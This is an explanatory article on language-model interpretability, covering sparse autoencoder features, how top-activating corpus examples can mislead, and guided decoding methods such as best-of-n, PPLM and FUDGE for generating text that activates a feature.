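# Generating Text That Activates a Language-Model Feature: Guided Decoding and Prompted Writing

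## Features, activating text and language-model priors

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behavior from the numbers it computes internally. In language models, they often study features. A feature is a neuron or a learned direction inside the network, and its activation is a number computed for each piece of text the model processes. Training produces features without labeling what they mean, so researchers have to find out what each one responds to, usually by looking at text that activates it. They can search an existing collection for such text or have a language model generate it. To generate it, they can let the feature's activation influence the choice of each next word, or ask a model in plain language for passages that should activate the feature.

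### From text to an activation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a hidden state, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which each layer updates using information from earlier tokens. By the later layers, the hidden state at "bank" differs between a passage about rivers and a passage about loans. A neuron is one unit inside a layer that outputs a single number at each token.

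Most neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, which makes them harder to study. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of a large public release of interpretability tools, describes neurons as active for many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also adopt in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, is superposition, in which a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving those concepts overlapping directions in the same space.

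A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to pull these overlapping directions apart. It takes a hidden state x and computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A second step uses the resulting long list of activations, f(x), to reconstruct the hidden state as a weighted sum, x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction from the dictionary, weighted by that feature's activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once, so nearly all activations are zero on any given token.

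To compute a dictionary feature's activation at a token, multiply the hidden state by the feature's row of weights, add an offset, and apply ReLU. If the product is 5.2 and the offset is −2, the activation is 3.2. If the product at another token is only 1.5, the sum is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the feature is inactive there. Many newer SAEs use a stricter cutoff. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs trained with JumpReLU, which sets every value below a positive threshold to zero, with a separate learned threshold for each feature. The paper calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not represent.

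In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a token. The strongest activations of the well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature are almost all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones are on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The strength of an activation therefore carries information beyond whether it is above zero.

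A neuron is part of the language model, whereas a dictionary feature is part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained afterwards to approximate the model's activations and may do so poorly. If a dictionary feature does not activate on a text that should activate it, the cause may be the SAE rather than the model.

A feature has a separate activation on each token, but researchers usually want one score per passage. In Google DeepMind's illustration of a feature related to idioms, the feature fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Suppose the activations across that phrase are 0, 0, 7, 1, 0 and 2 (invented numbers). Researchers commonly take the maximum, here 7. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, do this for text that spans several tokens, and *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*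 (2026) uses the same rule. An average would give a low score to a feature that fires on only one word in a long passage. But a longer passage has more chances to contain a token that raises the maximum, so it is best to compare passages of similar length. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, instead use only the activation at the last token.

### Where activating text comes from

The standard way to find out what a feature responds to is to run the model over a large corpus and keep the passages that activate the feature most strongly, called the top-activating corpus examples. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile, an open text collection, and kept the 64 strongest passages for one neuron. The scan takes a lot of compute, but one pass covers thousands of features, whereas generating new text takes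 roughly the same compute again for each additional feature. Corpus search is therefore better suited to surveying a whole dictionary of features, and generation to studying a few features closely, particularly when the corpus lacks the passages that would show what they respond to.

In guided decoding, a language model proposes candidates for the next token, and a score based on the feature's activation helps decide among them. The method therefore needs access to the model's internals at every step. It produces text that activates the feature when the model processes it as input, and it does not alter the hidden states. In steering, by contrast, researchers add a feature's direction to the hidden state while the model writes, to test how the feature affects output. For example, when Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model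 began to identify itself as the bridge.

In prompted writing, a model writes the text first, and researchers then run it through the model that contains the feature to measure the feature's activation. *SAEExplainer* (2026) contains a typical prompt, which describes a feature and asks for a set number of diverse sentences in natural, grammatical English, each 15 to 30 words long, that should activate the feature strongly. Any capable model can do the writing without access to activations, but it works only from what the prompt contains. If the description leaves out much of what activates the feature, the sentences will probably miss it too.

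### Why maximization alone yields gibberish

One could instead search directly for the string of tokens that gives the highest activation. Researchers who study image networks tried the equivalent years earlier, under the name feature visualization, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes as generating examples of what a network, or a part of it, responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from a random image and repeatedly adjust it, without further constraints, to raise the activation of a network's "bell pepper" unit. This produces what they call a "rubbish example", an image that activates the unit but has no recognizable content.

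Text behaves the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^56 strings of twelve tokens, and almost none of them are sentences. Training shapes a feature's response to natural text but does little to constrain its response to other strings, so the highest activations tend to come from those other strings. Thompson and colleagues searched for text that activates a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They found the nearly readable fragment "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", with an activation of 2.59, and "OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense CopyrightSent", which reaches 6.71 but from which a human reader can learn almost nothing.

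Researchers keep the search near natural writing by using a language-model prior, which is the probability that a language model gives to a text. They usually express it as cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the cross-entropy is 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, or 4 in this example.

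Thompson and colleagues combine the two quantities in one objective for a text t:

L(t) = f(t) − λ × cross-entropy(t)

The first term is the feature's activation, and λ controls how strongly unnatural text is penalized. At λ = 0, the search can return gibberish. At a very high λ, it returns bland text to which the model assigns high probability, regardless of how strongly the text activates the feature. Because cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the text divided by its length, subtracting it amounts to adding a multiple of the log-prior. Guided decoding incorporates the prior differently, by drawing its candidates from a language model's predictions.

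The range of cross-entropy values that counts as natural depends on the scoring model and the length of the text. Thompson and colleagues measured a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1 for twelve-token slices of the Pile under Pythia-12B, and they treat anything below about 6 as plausibly natural. Of the two prompts above, the readable one scores 4.4 and the garbled one 12. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) accept a wider band, from 3 to 9, to match the range in human writing. They set a lower bound because text with very low cross-entropy often repeats the same word. On a subset of their texts, human fluency ratings correlated at 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, so cross-entropy seems to work as a rough measure of fluency.

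A language-model prior can limit how strongly the generated text activates a feature. Thompson and colleagues optimized prompts toward 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and compared them with the best matches from 100 million tokens of the Pile. Without a fluency limit, the optimized prompts produced stronger activations, but with cross-entropy below 6, the corpus passages did slightly better. Much of the gain from unconstrained search therefore comes from text outside ordinary language. A feature may also respond to misspellings, code or markup to which the scoring model assigns low probability. A heavy penalty can hide these triggers, so no single λ suits every feature.

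Later experiments use two gradient-guided token search methods as comparisons. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which comes from work on attacking chat models, starts with a complete prompt and uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the objective. It then tries a sample of those swaps, keeps the best prompt and repeats. Thompson and colleagues' Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) adds the cross-entropy penalty and maintains several prompts at once, each selected under a different λ. The resulting prompts range from readable and weakly activating to garbled and strongly activating. EPO with one prompt and λ = 0 is equivalent to GCG.

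### Showing a feature and testing an explanation

People generate activating text for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to visualize a feature by showing what activates it most strongly. The other is to test an explanation, a sentence in ordinary language about what the feature responds to.

Thompson and colleagues studied another Pythia-12B neuron whose strongest activations don't show everything it responds to. Over 60 runs of EPO, it reached activations of up to 10.16 on strings with phrases such as "for example". It also responds to "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and responds strongly to odd combinations like "ie for example". These strings are informative about what activates the neuron most, but they are incomplete support for the explanation "fires on phrases that introduce an example", because the pattern holds only for activations above about 5. Below that level, many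 unrelated prompts activate the neuron.

To test the explanation, a researcher has to derive predictions from it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for such explanations along these lines in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They class an explanation as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. The evidence is stronger if the explanation correctly predicts which unseen texts will activate the feature and which will not. The strongest grade requires hard negatives (texts that nearly fit the explanation but should not activate the feature), counterexamples, and evidence that the explanation distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

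Texts for testing a feature's explanation should be a fair sample of what the explanation covers, along with near misses. They don't need to activate the feature as strongly as possible. Prompted writing is usually better suited to producing these texts, while guided decoding is better suited to visualization. But guided decoding can also help test an explanation, because a fluent passage that strongly activates the feature and is unrelated to the explanation is good evidence against it.

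Huang and colleagues state the standard in its strict form. An explanation is correct if the neuron fires on all the texts that fit it and on no others. It can therefore fail in two directions, and each has its own measure. Take an invented feature with the explanation "mentions of watermelon", and suppose a researcher tries it on 200 passages:

| Passages | Feature fires | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
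| 100 that mention watermelon | 70 | 30 |
| 100 that do not | 5 | 95 |

Sensitivity is the share of texts with the property on which the feature activates, here 70%. Specificity is the share of texts without the property on which it does not activate, here 95%.

The specificity figure depends heavily on which passages fill the second row. A dictionary feature does not activate on most text, so almost any explanation will look specific when tested against random passages about tax law and football. If the researcher instead uses near-copies of the watermelon passages, with cantaloupe or papaya in place of watermelon, and the feature activates on 60 of the 100, specificity drops to 40% and "sweet fruit" becomes a better explanation than "watermelon". Such near-copies, which change one property and keep the rest, are called counterfactual texts.

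Papers use these terms differently. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the share of a feature's activations in which the concept is present, which statisticians call precision. In the first test that would be 70 out of 75, or 93%. In a natural corpus, where only one passage in a thousand might mention watermelon, a feature with the same error rates would fire on about 70 watermelon passages for every 5,000 others, and the share would be 1.4%. Huang and colleagues use "precision" for the share of matching texts on which the neuron fires, which is sensitivity as defined above. They treat the explanation as a predictor of the neuron, whereas Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, treat the feature as a classifier of the concept.

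A low score can mean that the description is inaccurate, or that the description is apt but the feature fires on only part of what it covers. As an example of the first case, Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described only as "belt". Sentences about leather belts will not activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that tests based on a description cannot easily distinguish the two cases for dictionary features, because both the features and their descriptions are imperfect.

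Sensitivity is also the harder of the two to measure. Templeton and colleagues could rate the text on which a feature fired, but they had trouble producing text about a concept in an unbiased way. They settled for a basic check, which found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A list of top-activating corpus examples doesn't help measure sensitivity, because it includes only passages on which the feature fired.

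## Top-activating corpus examples and how they can mislead

Most explanations of features begin with a search through existing text. The search is simple, but the choice of corpus and passages to read can change the conclusion.

### How a corpus search works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a typical search in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They split 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, an open text collection, into about 39,000 passages of 256 tokens. They ran each passage through the language model and the SAE, and recorded which tokens each feature fired on and how strongly. A feature's top-activating corpus examples are those with the highest recorded activations. To get an explanation of each feature, they showed another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe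 what the examples had in common.

Researchers can also sample from further down the list. Templeton and colleagues divide the range between zero and the maximum activation into buckets of equal width and draw passages at random from each. Paulo and colleagues use deciles, ten groups with equal numbers of passages. The two methods can give very different samples. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages, with a maximum activation of 10 and 900 activations below 2. Nine of the ten deciles then lie below 2, but only one of five equal-width buckets does.

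Searching a corpus has advantages over generating text. The passages are natural, and some are ones nobody would think to write. For example, Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for transit infrastructure, such as trains, tunnels and bridges, that also fires on wormholes and, weakly, on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Researchers can also count how often a feature fires in natural text and how many of those cases fit an explanation. They can't get these counts from generated passages, because whoever writes the passages decides how many mention the concept.

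One pass through the corpus finds examples for every feature, which keeps the cost low. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations for a million features with their setup would cost $200. Checking the explanations costs more, roughly $600 to $700 per 100,000 features with 100 examples each. Graham and colleagues tested in *ContextBench* whether the best corpus passages activate a feature as strongly as generated text.

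### The same neuron in four corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) is the best-known warning about this method. BERT is an older Google language model that researchers mostly use to represent text rather than to write it. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked up the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in four datasets: Wikipedia, a collection of books, questions from Quora and a question-answering dataset. A neuron's top sentences within one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another dataset could have a different theme that was just as obvious. In their main example, neuron 221, a researcher with only one of the datasets could have written a simple and convincing explanation that the others contradict.

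To measure how common this was, annotators read the top sentences from each of the four datasets and noted any pattern. They found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. If each neuron encoded a single concept that appeared in all four datasets, the figure would be close to one. The annotators also judged random directions, which combine the activations of many neurons with random weights, and found them about as meaningful as the neurons. A clear theme in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model's computation.

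Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, common corpora cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences, so searching one finds only part of what a neuron responds to. Second, sentences with similar hidden states in BERT tend to have similar meanings, and the highest-scoring sentences in any direction often lie close together, so they may share a topic even if the direction has no particular meaning. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

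A simplified example shows how narrow corpora can produce the illusion. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.6a + 0.8b, where a measures how much a sentence is about singing and b measures how much it is about naval battles. In a corpus of album reviews, b is near zero, so the top sentences are those most about singing. In a corpus of military history, a is near zero, so the same neuron seems to detect naval battles. Any other pair of positive weights would give the same two rankings, which helps explain why random directions can look as meaningful as neurons.

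SAE training favors directions that are active on few tokens, which ought to make SAE features less prone to this problem than BERT's neurons. The evidence from random controls is mixed. Paulo and colleagues used a detection test, in which a language model reads an explanation and predicts which unseen passages activate the feature. The median accuracy was 74% for a trained SAE and 54% for one with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. So a test on unseen passages can expose random directions that might look meaningful in a list of examples. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), baselines that keep some components of the SAE random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. With a gap that small, a high score is weak evidence that training has found the model's own concepts.

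### What the top examples leave out

Some features respond to concepts that rarely appear in the corpus. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of appearing in a 10-million-token search. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired on their RedPajama sample and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Most of the features that never fired on RedPajama were therefore working, but the sample lacked text that activates them. Templeton and colleagues warn of a similar gap in their own examples, because they searched public text that contains none of the assistant dialogues used to fine-tune Claude. A feature specific to those dialogues may have poor examples or none.

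Even when a feature has many examples, they may share several properties that never appear separately in the corpus. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python function. The feature could be responding to Python, typos or bugs, and more misspelled Python variables would not show which. In further tests, it also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on code that divides by zero, but not on typos in English prose. The researchers concluded that it responds to a broad range of errors in code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, raise the same concern about features that seem to detect reasoning, since passages of reasoning also contain characteristic words and phrases.

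Top examples can also misrepresent the weaker activations, which are usually much more common. For one Gemma feature, Paulo and colleagues used top examples to get the explanation "the concept of a buffer", which covered physical barriers, chemistry and data processing. Examples from the whole activation range showed that the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and the name "Buffy", which suggests that it depends partly on spelling. The explanation based on the whole range reached 93% accuracy on detection, compared with 74% for the one based on top examples.

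A list of activating passages also doesn't show which similar passages don't activate the feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. Since every pet is an animal, "animals" fits the list of activating examples as well as "pets" does. Only examples with animals that aren't pets can distinguish the two explanations. The problem can be severe in practice. Tian and colleagues found features with explanation scores above 0.9 that never fired on generated passages resembling the features' activating examples.

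### How well the remedies work

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend searching several corpora. This will reveal some misleading explanations, but a disagreement between corpora can be hard to interpret. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored explanations for the same dictionary features on the Pile, C4 (another general web collection), Wikipedia and GitHub code. They summarized the agreement with the intraclass correlation:

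ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means each feature gets roughly the same score whichever corpus the examples come from. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Across two models and four scoring methods, the values ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

Some of this is expected, because a feature for code should score differently on Wikipedia, but that can't easily explain the difference between the Pile and C4. With one scoring method, the ten highest-scoring features on the Pile and the ten highest on C4 overlapped less than two random selections would. But drawing new examples from the same corpus also reshuffled the rankings, so much of the apparent effect of the corpus may be sampling noise. Each corpus sample had only 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues searched, and larger samples might give steadier results.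 Researchers who compare corpora should therefore draw several samples from each one, to see how much results vary within a corpus.

Mean detection scores on the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. The stable average is reassuring when comparing whole dictionaries, but not when trying to learn what one feature does.

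Sampling across the activation range helps a little on average. Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples for the explaining model, then scored each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 silent ones. Besides detection, they used fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones the feature fires on, and an embedding score, which measures whether the explanation is closer in meaning to activating passages than to silent ones. The median scores were:

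| Examples shown | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random from all activating passages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Spread across activation levels | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gains on detection and fuzzing are small, even though this test gives weak activations as much weight as strong ones. Explanations based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but missed more of those that activate it weakly. Broad sampling can also hide a clear pattern. For one feature, the explanation based on the top examples was about food and leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The explanation based on random examples was a vague description of prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and scored 0.54 and 0.57. It seems best to show both kinds of example and keep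 track of which is which.

All these scores depend on how well a model writes and reads explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test features without them. They show a judge five short passages. Four activate a feature and come from the same decile, and the fifth, the "intruder", activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick out the intruder, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. On 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, human judges were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time on the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The human judges were the researchers themselves, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85.

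The intruder test addresses one possible explanation for the BERT result, that judges imagine patterns in unrelated passages. A judge who does this will not find the intruder more often than chance. The test does not address the misleading effect of narrow corpora, though. A neuron that seems to detect singing in album reviews and naval battles in military history could pass easily in either corpus.

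Paulo and Belrose also used the test to check whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. This time all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. With four weak passages and one strong one, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the clearest example of what the weak ones had in common, so the model picked another. The 51% figure is still evidence that the strongest examples of many features are recognizably different from the weakest.

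None of this shows where a feature stops firing. That requires passages that come close to activating it. Random passages that don't activate the feature are too easy a test, as in the watermelon example. Paulo and colleagues add that such passages rarely contain the word a feature fires on, so they can't show whether it fires on that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They found these more effective at refuting explanations, which tend to be too broad.

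A corpus search can find such close matches only if the corpus contains them. If the corpus has no typos in ordinary prose, for example, a researcher studying the code-error feature has to write some or ask a language model to write them.

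## Guided decoding: sampling fluent text that activates a feature

Guided decoding uses a feature's activation to influence which words a language model chooses as it writes. The main idea comes from work on images, where researchers also had to keep the search for strong activations from producing meaningless output.

### Image generators

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used an image generator to restrict the search to realistic pictures. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. They generated a picture from a code, measured how strongly it activated the neuron they were studying, and used gradients to adjust the code, rather than individual pixels, to raise the activation. They repeated these steps, keeping each number in the code close to the range that real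 photographs produce. For many neurons, this produced recognizable objects, such as table lamps and lipsticks, instead of the "rubbish examples" of an unrestricted search.

The pictures might reflect the generator's biases rather than what the neuron responds to. To check, the researchers trained three new networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary images and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the images by shuffling their quarters for the first network, swapping their color channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. When they used the same generator as before, the pictures for neurons trained on altered images came out shuffled, miscolored or blurred, so the generator could still show what those neurons had learned.

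This test doesn't settle whether a neuron responds to the context shown in its picture. The researchers argue that if a picture made for a lawn mower neuron contains grass, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may add grass only because lawn mowers usually stand on it. Similarly, a language model writing about a bridge will often mention water, whether or not the feature responds to water.

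The method also produced little variety. For a neuron that detects cardoons, a thistle-like plant, it kept returning close-ups of a single plant against a green background. These closely matched the real photographs that activate the neuron most, so maximizing was as narrow as listing the top-activating examples. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) so replaced maximizing with sampling. Each step of their sampler combines a move toward a typical image of any class, a move toward a higher score for the chosen class, and random noise for variety. A search that produces rubbish examples uses only the second move. The researchers expected the approach to work for many other kinds of data.

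### The target distribution for text

For text, a language model can play the part of the image prior. The aim is to sample from this distribution:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βa(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the language model's probability for a text x, a(x) is the feature's activation on it, and β controls how much the activation counts. Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(βa(x)) over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0 the distribution is the language model's own. Each extra unit of activation multiplies a text's relative probability by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 2.

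Suppose only four texts are possible:

| Text | Probability p(x) | Activation a(x) | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.90 | 0 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Weak match | 0.09 | 2 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Clear match | 0.0099 | 5 | 44% | 20% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001 | 8 | 9% | 80% |

At β = 1 the clear match is the most probable text, although the language model alone would write it less than 1% of the time. At β = 2 the gibberish is the most probable. The clear match ranks first only when β is between about 0.9 and 1.5, and a researcher won't know such limits in advance. The limits also depend on the scale of the feature's activations. Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the feature's maximum on corpus text to compare features, and the same step would give a particular β roughly the same effect for every feature.

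Among texts of n tokens, the one with the highest q(x) also maximizes Thompson and colleagues' EPO objective with a fluency penalty of λ = n/β. For twelve tokens and β = 2, λ is 6. EPO looks for the best text, whereas a sampler returns many texts in proportion to q(x). Some of these have only moderate activations, and this variety is useful for testing an explanation.

The same distribution turns up in reinforcement learning, where developers train a language model to earn a high reward. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the activation as the reward, the trained model's distribution r should maximize

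average activation under r − (1/β) · KL(r, p)

This expression equals (log Z − KL(r, q))/β. Z does not depend on r, so the maximum is at r = q. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) set out this equivalence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (their β is the inverse of the one here). They also show that without the penalty, the best r puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, which in the table is the gibberish. One could fine-tune a separate model for every feature with the penalty to approximate q, but guided decoding aims at the same distribution without changing the model's weights.

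Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target distribution and sampling from it as separate problems. This distinction helps diagnose failures. If a good sampler returns gibberish, β is too high. If it returns only bland text, β may be too low, or the sampler may have missed fluent texts that activate the feature.

The target can also be a yes-or-no condition, such as an activation of at least 4. Texts that meet it keep their relative probabilities under the language model, and all other texts get probability zero. In the example, the clear match would then get 99% of the probability and the gibberish 1%, because activation above the threshold doesn't make a text more likely. A threshold seems safer for testing explanations, and a researcher can set it from the feature's activations on corpus text.

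### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest method samples n texts from the language model without guidance, runs each through the model that contains the feature, and keeps the one with the highest activation. In the example, the texts with an activation of 5 or more have a combined probability of 0.01, so 100 samples have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of including at least one. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 samples. If the feature fires on only one text in a million, 100 samples have a 0.01% chance of including one, and a 50% chance would take nearly 700,000 samples.

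Best-of-n needs no gradients or training, and it rarely returns gibberish because the language model rarely writes any. In the example, 100 samples have only a 1% chance of including the gibberish text. A well-chosen prompt can reduce the number of samples needed. If asking for stories about sailing raises the share of activating texts from one in a million to one in a hundred, 100 samples are often enough. But the researcher then has to guess what activates the feature, which may be what they want to find out.

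### Scoring a half-written text

Best-of-n is wasteful because it finishes every text before checking any of them. Abandoning poor texts early and developing promising ones would use less computation, but a half-written text may show no activation yet. For example, the idiom feature that fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" may have zero activation after "hit the". In models that process text from left to right, later words cannot change earlier activations, so a passage's maximum activation can only stay the same or rise as the text grows. However, the maximum so far gives little indication of how much it will rise.

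A sampler therefore needs to forecast the final activation. For the target distribution above, the ideal forecast for an unfinished text is the average of exp(βa(x)) over all the ways the language model might complete it. Suppose 10% of the completions of one opening reach an activation of 5 and the rest stay at 0, while every completion of a second opening reaches 2. At β = 1, the forecasts are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 148.4 = 15.7 for the first opening and 7.4 for the second. The first has the higher forecast even though its average activation is only 0.5, compared with 2 for the second. Real text has too many possible completions to compute the ideal forecast exactly.

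### PPLM: gradients on hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adapted the image sampler to text. Jason Yosinski worked on both image papers and on this one. The method, PPLM, makes use of the fact that a language model stores numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, and consults them when it predicts the next one. For each new token, PPLM works as follows:

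1. Run the language model on the text so far and compute a score for the desired attribute, such as a topic.
2. Calculate gradients to find which small changes to the stored numbers would raise the score, and make those changes. Repeat this 3 to 10 times.
3. Recompute the next-token probabilities from the changed numbers and sample a token.

Two safeguards keep the text fluent. The gradient step penalizes moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the unmodified model. The sampler then takes a weighted geometric mean of the modified and original probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the modified ones. This second correction is mild. With a weight of 0.9, a token that has a probability of 0.5 under the modified model and 0.001 under the original gets 0.27 before rescaling.

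Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. They guided it toward seven topics, each defined by a list of words, and toward very positive or very negative sentiment, defined by a small classifier. People judged whether each text had the attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5:

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Correct sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
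|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unguided, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| PPLM, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For sentiment, choosing the best of several unguided samples did about as well as one PPLM sample and gave more fluent text. GPT-2 often writes positive or negative sentences without guidance, so there were good candidates to choose from. It seldom wrote about the chosen topic without guidance, and the gradients made a much larger difference for topics than for sentiment. Most dictionary features activate on very little text, so they are probably as hard to target as topics, or harder.

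To apply PPLM to a feature, one would replace the attribute score with the feature's activation. While a dictionary feature is inactive, ReLU holds its activation at zero, so there is no gradient to follow. One would therefore use the value before ReLU, which still shows whether a change brings the feature closer to firing. Changes to the stored numbers can also raise the activation even if the words stay the same, so a researcher has to run the finished text through the unmodified model and count only the activation measured there.

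PPLM also doesn't really predict the final activation. With the sentiment classifier, it evaluates only the effect of the next token. The gradients might help once the text is close to a trigger, but they may not help set one up several words in advance.

### FUDGE: reweighting the next token

Yang and Klein (2021) added a forecast in *FUDGE*. They left the language model's internals alone and adjusted only its next-token probabilities, using Bayes' rule:

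P(next token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far + next token)

The language model supplies the first factor on the right, and a small classifier supplies the second, the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein took complete texts, cut each one off at every point, and labeled every fragment according to whether the whole text had the attribute. To save time, they considered only the 200 most probable next tokens when generating.

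Here is how one step might look for the idiom feature, with invented numbers. The text so far is "He really hit":

| Next token | Language model | Forecast that the feature will fire | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0400 | 87% |
| it | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.0035 | 8% |
| him | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 5% |

None of these tokens activates the feature, but after "the", the text can still become "hit the nail on the head". Yang and Klein saw this kind of preparation in their results. When they used a list of target words to guide a model toward the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list, but it led easily to a mention of Earth, which was.

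Yang and Klein also tested FUDGE on a task that requires planning. Given the first line of each closing couplet in Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the meter and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM and the unguided model. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time because the automatic checker was strict. The guided lines were less natural than unguided text, with an average perplexity of 71 compared with 44. PPLM's lack of planning may not fully explain its failure, because its classifiers were also poor at predicting meter and rhyme from the model's last hidden layer.

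To get training labels for a feature, a researcher would have the language model write many texts and measure the feature's activation on each. The classifier would then be trained to predict, from a text's opening words, whether the full text's activation will pass a threshold. The classifier would also save a lot of computation. Measuring the feature directly for 200 candidates at each of 20 tokens would take 4,000 evaluations per text, and still wouldn't predict the finished text's activation.

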